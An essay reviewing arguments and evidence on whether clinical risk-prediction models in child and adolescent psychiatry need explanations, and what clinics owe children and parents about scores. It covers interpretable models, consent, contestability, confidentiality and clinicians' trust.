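Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make the case for reasons. They analysed technical, legal, medical and ethical arguments about decision support and ran no experiment. Their main argument comes down to four premises:

1. Even a well-tested system gives wrong results for some patients.
2. The clinician has to catch these errors, choose what to do for the patient and answer for the decision.
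3. A bare score gives her nothing to compare with what she knows about the patient.
4. An explanation does.

They conclude that decision support for critical decisions should come with explanations, and that good performance alone is enough only where nobody can provide them.

Suppose the software rates a boy's risk of self-harm as high, but his psychiatrist thinks it is low. If she sees only the score, she can overrule it or defer to it. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors in this position will routinely defer, because following the software is easier to defend if something goes wrong. With an explanation, she might find that the score is based mainly on two emergency visits, which she knows were for asthma. She would then have a reason to overrule it, which she could record in his notes.

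Requiring an explanation for each risk score holds software to a stricter standard than doctors apply to a blood test. A doctor knows the chemistry behind the test but can't explain why a particular sample gave a particular value. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining how a system reaches its results in general and explaining a single result. They think the general explanation may be enough for some low-risk uses, but that other uses need both.

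Zhou and Geng apply the demand to adolescents with depression and anxiety. They object to feature-importance plots that serve as decoration. They think a useful display shows why a young person was flagged and what to do about it. The information a clinician needs depends on the task. For a waiting list, she needs a few reliable reasons for seeing one adolescent before another. During treatment, she needs to know whether a change in the score reflects real deterioration or an ordinary bad week. If the model predicts that a treatment will fail, she needs to know whether to adjust the medication, change the therapy or involve the family or school.

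An explanation describes the model's calculation, but the clinician's questions are about the child. The premise that explanations give her what she needs is therefore the most open to challenge. The boy in foster care had half the girl's risk, yet his explanation showed the same four bars. A long bar for poor sleep also doesn't show that treating the sleep problem would help. An explanation can suggest what to ask about, but the clinician needs other evidence to choose a treatment.

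Amann and colleagues accept part of this. They expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, which affect a whole group of patients, and much less with random ones. Their best example is a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that picked out high-risk patients from X-rays. It performed far worse at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its sickest patients. An explanation could have shown the developers that the model was using the wrong part of the image. In their account, however, the poor results elsewhere came before the reason for them was found. Developers also have time to study many explanations, whereas a clinician with one patient and one set of bars is much less likely to notice such a pattern.

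### A model that people can read in full

Explaining a complex model is the wrong remedy, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She would replace black boxes with interpretable models, for these reasons:

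1. An explanation made after the fact can never match a complex model completely.
2. The user can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in the case in front of her, so it gives her no good ground for trusting the score.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, it is possible to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

If all three hold, a hospital gains nothing by choosing the black box.

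Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice, which estimates from more than 130 factors whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with three rules that a computer program found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules and COMPAS made errors at similar rates. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison is a better argument against secrecy than against complex machine learning.

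Longer lists of inputs also create more chances for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With five entries it is about 5%.

A short model also makes it easier to account for facts it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A psychiatrist using a five-line points table for suicide risk could see that no line covers the tablets a thirteen-year-old has been saving. She would still have to judge how much they add to the risk, but she would know that the score didn't already include them.

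Programs can search for short models directly. In one version of the problem that Rudin describes, the program looks through a family of models, such as decision trees, for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size might be the number of conditions and λ is the price of adding one. At λ = 0.01, a further condition has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose one tree has 20 conditions and misclassifies 10% of cases, while another has 5 and misclassifies 12%. At λ = 0.01 their totals are 0.30 and 0.17, so the program prefers the short tree. At λ = 0.001 the totals are 0.120 and 0.125, and it prefers the long one. Finding the best short model can take a great deal of computing, and someone who knows the field has to help choose the inputs. Rudin admits both costs but thinks them small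 beside the cost of a flawed model in a serious decision.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that good simple models are common. Limited data rarely single out one best model. Many models that calculate in different ways will do about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it can't guarantee a good simple model for any particular task, so someone has to try to build one to find out.

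Rudin would like a rule that makes suppliers try interpretable models. It would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital could ask for that figure before buying a tool, even without a rule.

The weak point in Rudin's argument is her claim that simpler models are equally accurate. She makes it mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, past diagnoses and questionnaire scores, though she is hopeful about images too. Amann and colleagues think simpler methods perform worse in many applications. The two sides can settle this only by comparing models on the same patients.

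### What simpler models lose in accuracy

*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) compared models of suicide risk using the records of about 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. The existing model was a logistic regression with 100 predictors, a weighted sum like the invented depression model. The newer models used about 1,500 predictors, including the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier visits. The most complex one combined a regression, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network.

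For suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit to a mental health specialist, the results on held-back data were as follows.

| | Regression with 100 predictors | Combined model with about 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Sensitivity when flagging roughly the top 1% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Average predicted risk in that group | 14.9% | 12.3% |

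The AUC rose by only 0.010, and the gain ranged from 0.006 to 0.020 across all outcomes and settings. Sensitivity also rose only slightly, but about 30,000 of the visits in the test data preceded an attempt, so the combined model identified roughly 650 more of them. It also flagged about 3,000 more visits in total.

The models differed more in calibration. In the highest-risk group, the regression predicted an average risk of 14.9%, but the observed rate was 10.4%. The combined model overestimated risk by about one percentage point. A health system could correct much of the regression's error by rescaling its scores, but could not have detected the error from the AUC alone.

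These results count against the assumption that predicting suicide attempts takes a complex model. They give Rudin only limited support, however, because she cites research suggesting that people can handle about five to nine items at once, and a regression with 100 weights far exceeds that. Shortreed and colleagues also note that even a logistic regression becomes complex as the number of predictors grows. Their comparison did not include a points table with five or ten lines, so how much accuracy, if any, such a table would lose remains unknown.

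The evidence for adolescents is also indirect. Patients aged 11 to 17 made about 11% of the specialist visits, and the researchers compared the models by race, ethnicity and sex but not by age. The Stanford study of children's speech had a similar result in a much smaller sample. Adding an analysis of language barely improved the prediction of a later diagnosis over a simple model. Zhou and Geng want developers to routinely test complex models for adolescents against simple information, such as recent symptoms, school attendance, and a parent's or teacher's concern.

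GGzE, a mental health provider that treats around 17,000 patients a year in the south of the Netherlands, faced the choice between the two kinds of model. In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026) followed the team that built a suicide risk model there. The team used data from 5,044 patients. The model estimates the risk of a suicide or suicide attempt within a month for inpatients with severe mental illness. It is not yet in clinical use.

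The data scientists first wanted to know whether the provider's records could support an accurate model. They chose a method that adds up many small decision trees, and it met their target. The clinicians saw the model's value but wanted to know why a patient's risk was high. They needed this to trust the result, plan treatment and account for their decisions, and they thought an evidence-based protocol would be easier to defend than a black box. The new aim, according to the notes of one meeting, was "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". The team kept the complex model and planned a dashboard to go with it.

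The case is good evidence that the two professions can want different things from the same tool, but it only weakly supports the claim that they had to choose between those things. Hummel and colleagues write that the complex model improved accuracy, but they give no figures for a simpler one when they describe the choice. They also learned the clinicians' views mostly from the development team rather than from the clinicians.

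The project also shows how a readable reason can mislead. The records contained no measure of how well patients got on with their clinicians, so the team represented "quality of the therapeutic relationship" by the number of primary practitioners a patient had during the stay. If a dashboard listed a poor relationship as a reason for high risk, it would be reporting changes of practitioner. Rudin's remedy would not help, because a points table with that label would have the same fault. The input that clinicians valued most, a suicide prevention questionnaire, was up to date in only 22% of cases. It was missing more often for patients under 18 than for older ones, although suicidal incidents were about as common in both groups.

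The clinicians accepted one limited use of the software, an alert that would prompt them to complete a questionnaire if the emotional tone of the daily staff notes grew worse and the patient had no recent one. A clinician needs little explanation for such an alert, because a false alarm only takes up the time of an assessment that the protocol requires anyway. The clinicians rejected a proposal to let the model choose which patients should get the questionnaire, because the model was still in development and should not replace established tools. That use would also have been riskier, since a wrongly low score could have left a patient without the assessment. How much explanation a score needs seems to depend a good deal on what the clinician will do, or stop doing, because of it.

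### Testing in place of explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors often don't understand why their methods work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. They also adjust their decisions for a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they may be unable to explain. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

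Put together with more recent criticism of explanation methods, the argument runs:

1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that nobody can fully explain, once good trials have shown that they work.
2. Researchers can test the accuracy of a score in much the same way as they test the effect of a treatment.
3. An after-the-fact explanation adds little evidence that a score is right, and it can make people think they understand the model when they don't.
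4. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain leads to more missed illness or more false alarms.

A general requirement to explain scores would therefore risk harming patients for little benefit.

The doubts about explanations come mainly from two papers published in 2021. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. Babic and colleagues think the growing consensus in favour of explanations overstates their benefits and understates their drawbacks. They call what people get from these explanations "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, since the reader has a plausible story but the opaque model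 still produces the score.

In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi did recommend explanations for auditing and monitoring systems to find flaws and biases. This fits the Mount Sinai case, where a specialist looking at many images could have found a flaw that a doctor looking at one might miss.

The philosophical basis for relying on tests is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended such a view for medical AI in 2021. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* takes the same approach to when a physician is justified in believing that a model is trustworthy, with a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care as one example. On this view, a child psychiatrist would not need to follow the calculation behind a score,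 but she would need good evidence that the model has been accurate for children like her patient. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance, which could give her that evidence. They are writing about neural networks and language models, but the same procedure would work for a risk score.

London also discusses a case that others have used to argue for interpretable models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The score correctly predicted who would die under usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

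The same could happen in child psychiatry. Weekly appointments after an overdose may reduce further attempts among adolescents. A model trained on these patients' records could then treat weekly appointments as a sign of low risk, and a busy service might use the low scores to decide whose appointments to cut. A test against past records would not reveal the danger, because the scores would match what had happened. A clinician reading a points table might well notice that weekly appointments lowered the score and ask why. This is probably the best argument for reading the model as well as testing it. A trial comparing patients whose doctors did and did not use the score could also reveal the problem, but only after some patients had lost their appointments.

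### How far a test result carries

The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the argument for testing. A drug acts on the body, and bodies differ less between hospitals than record-keeping does. A model may depend on how local staff refer patients, write notes or choose an X-ray machine. If it does, its accuracy at one hospital is weaker evidence of its accuracy at another than a good drug trial is of the drug's effect elsewhere.

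In a hypothetical example, two clinics each have 1,000 children, 50 of whom will later get an ADHD diagnosis. The first clinic refers only 50 children to a specialist, and 30 of them get the diagnosis. The second routinely refers 300, and 40 of them get it. Referred children therefore have a 60% risk of diagnosis at the first clinic and a 13% risk at the second. A model trained at the first clinic could do very well there but badly overstate the risk of most referred children at the second.

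London could reply that drug trials have a similar problem, and he points out that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. Researchers can also measure and improve a model's accuracy more easily than a doctor's. This is a fair answer, but it means every new clinic should test the model on its own patients and keep testing it as its practices change.

Testing a model's accuracy in a single clinic is hard when the outcome is rare. A clinic that sees 500 new adolescents a year, 1% of whom will attempt suicide, would have five cases a year and need 20 years to collect 100. If the model predicts an outcome four years ahead, the first results would arrive four years after the first scores. Clinics could pool their records, but this might hide the local differences they wanted to find. In the meantime, staff who can read the model can see that it gives weight to referrals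 and ask whether referrals mean the same thing in their clinic.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most risk scores have met. A drug trial shows what happens to patients who get the drug. A test of accuracy shows only whether a score predicted what happened, not whether patients did better because a clinician saw it. Zhou and Geng ask for studies of whether care guided by a model improves outcomes for young people, which in London's analogy would be the equivalent of the lithium trials.

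Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often use treatments based on experience alone, but they don't think this excuses withholding an available explanation. This would be hard to dispute if explanations had no drawbacks. Babic and colleagues argue that they can do harm, because a false sense of understanding could lead a clinician to follow a score she should have questioned.

A less accurate model could also do more good than a more accurate one if clinicians were more willing to act on it. Suppose a black box flags 80 of every 100 adolescents who will become ill, but clinicians act on only half of those flags, so 40 adolescents get help. An interpretable model flags 70, clinicians act on four-fifths of those flags, and 56 get help. The advantage would shrink if clinicians also became more willing to act on false alarms. The net benefit depends on how clinicians respond to each model,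 so it can't be predicted from the models alone.

### What experiments would have to show

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms of explanation methods and links the renewed debate to the growing use of certified AI tools. Both sides call for testing. Amann and colleagues want explanations in addition to clinical validation, and Zhou and Geng ask for calibration, tests on outside data and explanations that a clinician can review. They disagree mainly about what an explanation adds to a score that has already tested well.

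Part of that disagreement is moral, because a clinician might owe a family her reasons even if sharing them did not make any risk score safer to use. The rest depends on two facts about clinicians.

*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer research and care, notes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust in AI, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the explanations are presented and how clinicians interpret them.

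In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, specialists agreed that health care should promote only warranted trust, meaning trust that is justified and well grounded. If explanations raise trust in good and bad scores alike, they make clinicians more willing to use a tool without making its use any safer.

The other question is whether explanations help clinicians notice when a score is wrong. If they do, that would confirm Amann and colleagues' strongest premise. If clinicians accept wrong scores at least as often with an explanation as without one, the warnings from Ghassemi and colleagues and from Babic and colleagues look justified. Testing Rudin's proposal requires a separate comparison between clinicians who can read the whole model and clinicians who see a complex model's score with explanatory bars beside it.

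## What children and parents are owed when a score is used

A family may have a claim to know that software scored their daughter, and why it gave her a high score, even if experiments showed that explanations neither help clinicians catch wrong scores nor change anyone's trust. Patients similarly have a claim to their own diagnosis even when no treatment exists. Arguments from consent, contestability, accountability and respect all support the family's claim, though they don't all require the same disclosures.

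### Consent

The argument from informed consent is the most familiar:

1. Except in an emergency, a clinician needs a family's permission to assess or treat a child.
2. Permission counts only if the family understands the facts that could reasonably change their answer.
3. The use of a risk score, how often it is wrong and what may follow from it are facts of this kind.

The clinician therefore has to disclose them before the family decides. Gerdes (2025) argues that an informed decision also requires an understandable account of how the model reached its result. She warns that without one, patients could face "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows software they can't understand and the patient follows the doctor.

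However, a patient can validly consent to lithium without being told how it works. A mother deciding whether her son should join a weekly prevention programme needs to know what it involves, how likely he is to become ill without it and how reliable that estimate is, but she does not need to see the model's weights. As Gerdes could reply, she would probably also want to know if the score depended on a questionnaire from two years ago, but a short list of the main inputs would be enough for that. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, asks only for practical explanations that leave some things out, combined with thorough testing in real clinics.

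Consent is harder to arrange when software scores everyone automatically. A hospital that ran a model like Duke's over all its records would score thousands of children before any clinician had met them. It could send every family a general notice with a chance to opt out, then talk properly with the families of flagged children. Those families could decide only what happened next, because the score would already exist.

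### A score that families can contest

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from a patient who thinks the software is wrong. They write about diagnosis in general, not about children or risk scores, but most of their argument carries over:

1. A medical result can harm a patient, discriminate against her or misuse her private data.
2. She has a right to protect herself against each of these, and therefore a right to contest the result.
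3. That right is empty if she can only say that she disagrees.
4. To make a case, she needs information about the result and how the clinic reached it.

They list 13 items of information, in four groups. The last column below applies each group to a child's score.

| What the family contests | What they can ask about | A possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Types of data and their sources | The "self-harm" in the record was a kitchen accident |
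| Bias | Training data, who labelled them, tests for bias | Nobody tested the model on children in foster care |
| Performance | Accuracy, how researchers tested it, key inputs, alternatives, what would reopen the decision | The test included no children under 12 |
| Division of labour | The role of the software, the role of the staff, who is responsible | The score ruled out an appointment before anyone had met the child |

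Ploug and Holm require a clinician who has used AI advice to tell the patient. They expect most patients to be satisfied with the clinician's own account, so further information is given only on request. Hospitals and developers must have that information ready, and hospitals must train staff to help patients judge whether an objection has a basis.

Ploug and Holm reject the worry that their list would rule out the most accurate models. The list requires very little information about the calculation itself, only the key inputs, so even a neural network can meet it. Collecting the information and training staff would cost money but would not make the models less accurate.

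Risk scores pose a harder problem, because one child's outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If a boy's score is 20%, his parents can challenge the entries, the tests or how the clinic used the score, but they can rarely show that it should have been 10%. Ploug and Holm suggest that a clinic could sometimes check one patient's result for bias by rerunning the model with changed inputs. That check would not reveal the bias in the score of the boy in foster care, which was too high, because foster care was not among the inputs.

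The explanations that software now provides are of limited use to someone with a complaint. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) describes patients who ask questions because they are uncertain, surprised or suspicious. An uncertain mother needs to know how accurate the score is and why the clinician relied on it. A father who expected his son to have autism, and is surprised by a high ADHD score, needs to know why the evidence supports ADHD rather than autism. A parent who suspects the supplier's motives needs facts about the supplier. Feature attribution does not fully answer any of these questions. Ploug and Holm overstate their case when they claim that these methods explain only how a system works in general, since LIME and SHAP both explain individual scores. Their main point still holds, because feature attributions do not include the clinician's reasons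 for following the score.

### Accountability and respect

Suppose the thirteen-year-old with the low suicide risk score goes home and takes her saved tablets. The argument from accountability concerns what her parents can find out afterwards:

1. People whom a decision has harmed should be able to learn what went wrong and who has to answer for it.
2. When a score played a part, the fault may lie with the supplier, the hospital or the clinician, and each can blame the others.
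3. Nobody can settle the question without a record of the inputs, the version of the model, the score, what the clinician saw and what she did.

The hospital should therefore keep such a record and let the parents have it. An official inquiry could study the record without the family's involvement, but inquiries often begin with a complaint, and parents can't complain about a score they have never heard of. A real drawback of sharing the record is that clinicians who fear blame may follow every flag. A hospital could reduce this by protecting clinicians who write down a good reason for overruling a score, which would work better than secrecy.

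Accountability is a stronger reason to store an explanation than to show it when the score is used. Suppliers update their models, so a score recalculated a year later may differ from the one the clinician saw.

Consent, contestability and accountability all matter partly because of the choices they allow or the harm they prevent. Respect may matter even without such effects. Imagine that a school secretly scores a girl for depression and, because of the result, gives her regular time with a kind counsellor. The score is accurate and the counsellor helps her. At 18 she finds out and is angry. If she has a fair complaint, it is probably this:

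1. A score is a judgement about a person, and adults may treat her differently because of it.
2. Respecting her includes being willing to justify that treatment to her and to hear her reply.
3. The school could do neither while it kept the score secret.

The school arguably owes the girl its own reasons for acting, rather than an account of the model's calculation. A feature attribution might seem disrespectful, because it compares her with strangers and may include inputs she finds insulting. Parental income, for example, was among the main predictors in Orygen's model of suicide attempts. Her counsellor could have told her that several things, including a computer's estimate, had made the staff worry about her, and asked whether they were right to worry. That conversation would have to be honest, but it would need almost no technical detail.

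### Whether clinicians meet the same standard

Clinicians can't fully explain their own judgements either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accept that transparency matters. They worry, however, that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to reject it:

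1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If that is so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The experiments can't show which standard is right.

The second premise looks weaker than the first, because if psychiatrists and software are equally opaque, perhaps both should explain more. Ploug and Holm roughly agree. They see no difference between clinicians and AI that would justify a double standard, and they want patients to be able to contest a clinician's diagnosis too. Patients would have to ask clinicians different questions, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two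 kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

Some reasons to expect more from software than from a psychiatrist are specific to child psychiatry. A parent can ask a psychiatrist a follow-up question, or mention that the child has been saving up tablets, and she may change her mind. Her explanation may make her reasoning sound tidier than it was, but the parent can question it. A mistake that one psychiatrist tends to make also affects only her own patients, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake in every clinic that buys it.

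The objection holds against anyone who demands the complete calculation behind every score, because no clinician could meet that demand. It is much weaker as an objection to telling a family that a score exists and how often it is wrong, because a good clinician already tells parents which tests she has used and how much she trusts them.

### When the patient is a child

All four arguments become more complicated when the person who gives consent is not the person being scored. *Ethical and social issues in prediction of risk of severe mental illness* (Neiders, Mežinska and van Haren, 2025) reviews 129 publications, of which 83 were theoretical and only 35 reported empirical research. Much of this literature concerns genetic tests, so applying it to risk scores requires care. Neiders and colleagues report that many countries accept the principle that clinicians should seek the assent of a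 child who can't legally consent. Assent is the child's own agreement, based on an explanation she can understand.

Children should have more say in the use of a score as they get older. The parents of a five-year-old with a high ADHD score decide for him, and he may need to hear only that the doctor wants to make school easier. A ten-year-old can understand that a computer has estimated her chances of becoming ill, and she can object. A 15-year-old may understand a risk of 20% as well as her parents do, and it would be hard to justify scoring her against her will unless she were in danger. These ages are illustrations, because children of the same age differ.

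A parent's consent doesn't cancel the child's other claims. The score describes the child, so the adults still owe her respect and a chance to object. Some of these claims have to wait until she is older. A girl given an ADHD score at five can contest it at 15 only if the clinic has kept the record and somebody has told her about it.

A parent and child may disagree about whether to learn the child's risk. In one interview study that Neiders and colleagues describe, most participants with a personal or family history of mood disorders wanted to test their children before adolescence. Most would have kept the result from the child until adulthood or until symptoms appeared. Some ethicists object that early testing takes away the child's chance to decide later whether to be tested. *Running in the FAMILY* describes a research project on how mental illness passes between generations. The project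 will also study the right of offspring not to know their risk.

The decision to predict a child's future health usually depends on whether knowing now would make useful help possible. If it wouldn't, the family can wait until the child is old enough to choose. Waiting does little harm with a genetic test, because the child's inherited genes will be the same at 18. But a risk score based on current symptoms goes out of date, and a four-year forecast made at the age of ten is useless by 18. The family can't leave that decision for the child to make later, so they need a better reason than curiosity to say yes. Being able to arrange extra school support for a child likely to have ADHD could be one.

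### A parent asks to see a 15-year-old's explanation

A 15-year-old girl tells her psychiatrist in confidence that she has been cutting herself and that she and her father fight constantly. She also sleeps badly and has missed four days of school, which is average. The clinic enters all of this into the invented four-input depression model, recording the fighting as a parental support score of 2 out of 10. The display shows +0.9 for self-harm, +0.6 for poor sleep and +0.3 for low parental support, and a risk of 23%. Her father learns that there is a score and asks to see the explanation.

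If the clinic showed the father everything, he would understand why the psychiatrist was worried, and he might lock away the blades. But it would also break his daughter's confidence, perhaps make the fighting worse, and put her at risk if the "conflict" included violence. She might also stop telling clinicians such things, which would harm her care and make her later scores less accurate.

A filtered explanation would leave out what the girl said in confidence and show her father only the bar for poor sleep. But her score is 23%, and poor sleep raises an average adolescent's risk only from 5% to 8%, so he could see that something else must account for the other 15 percentage points. If the clinic has published the model's weights, he can work out what it is. Without self-harm, a girl with her sleep and attendance could score at most 12%, even with a parental support score of zero, so her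 record must include self-harm. Hiding all the bars would not help, because he could work this out from the score alone. A more complex model would make this harder, but a filter that showed only poor sleep could still mislead him, and he may spend the next month worrying about bedtimes.

The third option is for the psychiatrist to explain the score herself. She first talks to the girl alone and asks what her father may know and whether she would like to tell him some of it herself. She then tells him that the clinic used a score, how reliable it is and what she recommends, including locking up medicines and blades. She also tells him that she is leaving out things his daughter told her in confidence. If he wants a figure, "above 10%" would be just about safe to share, since poor sleep and very low support could produce it without self-harm.

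This option gives the father less than he asked for but nothing false, and it seems the best of the three in most cases. But he has to trust the psychiatrist about what she withholds, which could include her own mistakes. A second clinician could check the full record for him. If the girl were in immediate danger, the psychiatrist might have to tell her parents about the self-harm without her agreement, whatever the model's score.

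### The harms of telling

Some clinicians would rather say less, because news of a risk can itself do harm. For *Presymptomatic Screening for Risks to Children's Mental Health*, Jansen, Mulder and Boekhold (2025) held focus groups with 34 professionals in North Macedonia, Slovenia, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden about screening healthy children for mental health risks. The participants worked in clinics, education or policy and did not need experience of such screening. Nobody took part as a parent or child, so the study is good evidence of what harms professionals fear but not of how often those harms occur.

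Participants in all six groups raised stigma. They expected some children to be bullied or to face lower expectations from teachers, and two Swedish participants thought that a risk status might make it harder to join the police or the army. But participants found it hard to explain how screening would cause the stigma. Neiders and colleagues note that most studies of stigma concern people who already have a mental disorder, and that there is too little evidence about people who are only at risk.

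Parents may suffer too. The professionals spoke of parents grieving for an illness that might never come, and of parents watching a child so closely for symptoms that it harms their relationship. They also feared that screening would make parents seem to blame for risks they can't control, such as poverty. Explaining the score could make this worse. A father who sees a bar for low parental support may well read it as an accusation, although it isn't evidence that he caused anything.

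Expecting an illness may also help bring it about. A German participant imagined a child visiting a psychiatrist four times a year to see whether the illness had broken out yet. A Slovenian participant thought that a teenager who knew he was at risk of psychosis might decide he was going to get it anyway and stop taking care of himself.

Neiders and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received results showing a genetic susceptibility to depression tended to report more past depressive symptoms. If risk scores had the same effect, a girl who learned that her risk was 23% might report more symptoms on her next questionnaire and get a higher score as a result. Fusar-Poli, Manchia and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations for precision psychiatry*, warn that telling someone about a risk may change it. A correct score would look like a false alarm if the child got help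 and her risk fell, and a harmful score would look accurate if the news itself made children ill.

Bad news isn't always harmful. Neiders and colleagues cite interviews with young adults at high risk of psychosis, which suggest that even a genetic test showing a raised risk could make some people happier and improve their self-esteem. However, the test was hypothetical, and the people interviewed were adults.

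These harms are a good reason to talk with families instead of sending them a letter, and a reason not to calculate a score when the clinic has no help to offer. Participants in several of the focus groups wanted every screening to include a conversation, partly because even many health professionals find it hard to tell a risk from an early symptom. The harms are a much weaker reason to calculate a score and hide it, because teachers and clinicians who know the score may still treat the child differently, and neither she nor her parents would know why.

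### Four separate duties

A clinic that uses a risk score has separate duties to tell the family that it is using one, explain the reasons for the score, say what is known about its accuracy, and offer a way to challenge it. Explaining the score does not fulfil the duty to discuss its accuracy. For example, a clinic could show a mother how much each factor contributed to her son's score without telling her that nobody had tested the model on children his age.

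| Duty | When it applies | What may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a score is used | Always, and beforehand if possible | Very little, since a notice is cheap |
| Give its accuracy | Before the family makes a choice that depends on the score | A lack of tests on similar children, which the clinic should admit |
| Give the reasons for it | When the family asks, or when the reasons affect the choice of care | The child's confidences, or doubts about whether the explanation matches the model |
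| Offer a way to challenge it | Whenever the score affects the child's care | Staff time, and the difficulty of disproving a probability |

The first duty, to tell children and parents that a score was used, has the broadest support. Nobody can refuse, contest or complain about a score without knowing that it exists. In a talk, Holm (2024) said that patients should at least know that AI was involved in their care, and how it was involved.

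A model's accuracy is useful to a family only if it is explained in terms they can apply to their own child. Most parents won't know what an AUC of 0.75 means. For a child with suicidal thoughts whom Orygen's model has flagged, a clinician could say that about 23 in 100 such children attempt suicide within four years and 77 do not. If the model has not flagged the child, the figure is about 7 in 100. The clinician should first ask how much the family wants to hear, as Fusar-Poli and colleagues recommend, because people differ and clinicians have a duty to offer information but not to insist on it.

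The duty to give reasons is the hardest to define, because a family may want to know either how the model produced the score or why the clinician made her recommendation. The clinician can always explain her recommendation. For example, she can say that she suggests weekly appointments because of what the child told her, and that the score added a little to her concern. She should also tell the family if the software doesn't explain the score, or if she has grounds to doubt the explanation. Using a complex model could therefore be compatible with this duty, provided that the score is never her only reason.

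A challenge is worth making only if somebody can act on it. The clinic should be able to correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, record that the family disputes it, or arrange for a second clinician to assess the child without seeing the number. Holm would add a right to refuse AI altogether and receive care from humans only. That right is harder to honour if the clinic uses scores to order its waiting list. A child whose parents refuse still needs a place on the list, so somebody has to assess her another way, soon enough that the refusal doesn't delay her appointment.

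## Whether explanations raise clinicians' trust

A clinic owes families honesty about a score whether or not its staff trust the software. But a score can't help children if clinicians ignore it, and developers often hope that explanations will raise clinicians' trust. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from clinicians' own reports. A large randomised trial among psychiatric staff tested general information rather than explanations of individual scores, and the studies closest to child psychiatry are small.

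### General information about the software

Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues (2025), in *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, ran their trial as an online survey in the Central Denmark Region. They invited 2,838 staff, of whom 780 completed it. One group read about how clinicians make decisions with the support of a machine learning model, a second read about clinical decisions made without one, and a third read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about how far they trusted or distrusted such systems.

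Trust was on average 5% higher in the group that read about machine learning than in the second group, which received information about psychiatric decisions (95% interval 2% to 9%), and 5% higher than in the third group (2% to 11%). Distrust was 4% lower than in the second group and 3% lower than in the third. The second group makes the result more convincing because its members also received information, but it did not have the same effect.

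The difference is small, and nearly three-quarters of the staff invited did not finish the survey. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who did, but the others might have reacted differently. The trial also covered psychiatric staff in general, not specifically those who treat children.

Perfalk and colleagues found that giving staff basic information about a type of software slightly raised their trust in it. The staff didn't have to judge a particular score, so the same text would presumably raise trust whether their hospital went on to buy a well-tested model or a bad one. The trial can't show whether bars beside a child's score would also raise trust.

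Surveys without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* (2026), psychiatrists with some training in AI reported higher trust (median 5 on a five-point scale) than those without (median 4). But psychiatrists who already like the technology may be more likely to sign up for training. The survey also seems to have measured trust as agreement that AI will become an important part of mental health care in the coming years, which a psychiatrist could firmly expect even while dreading it.

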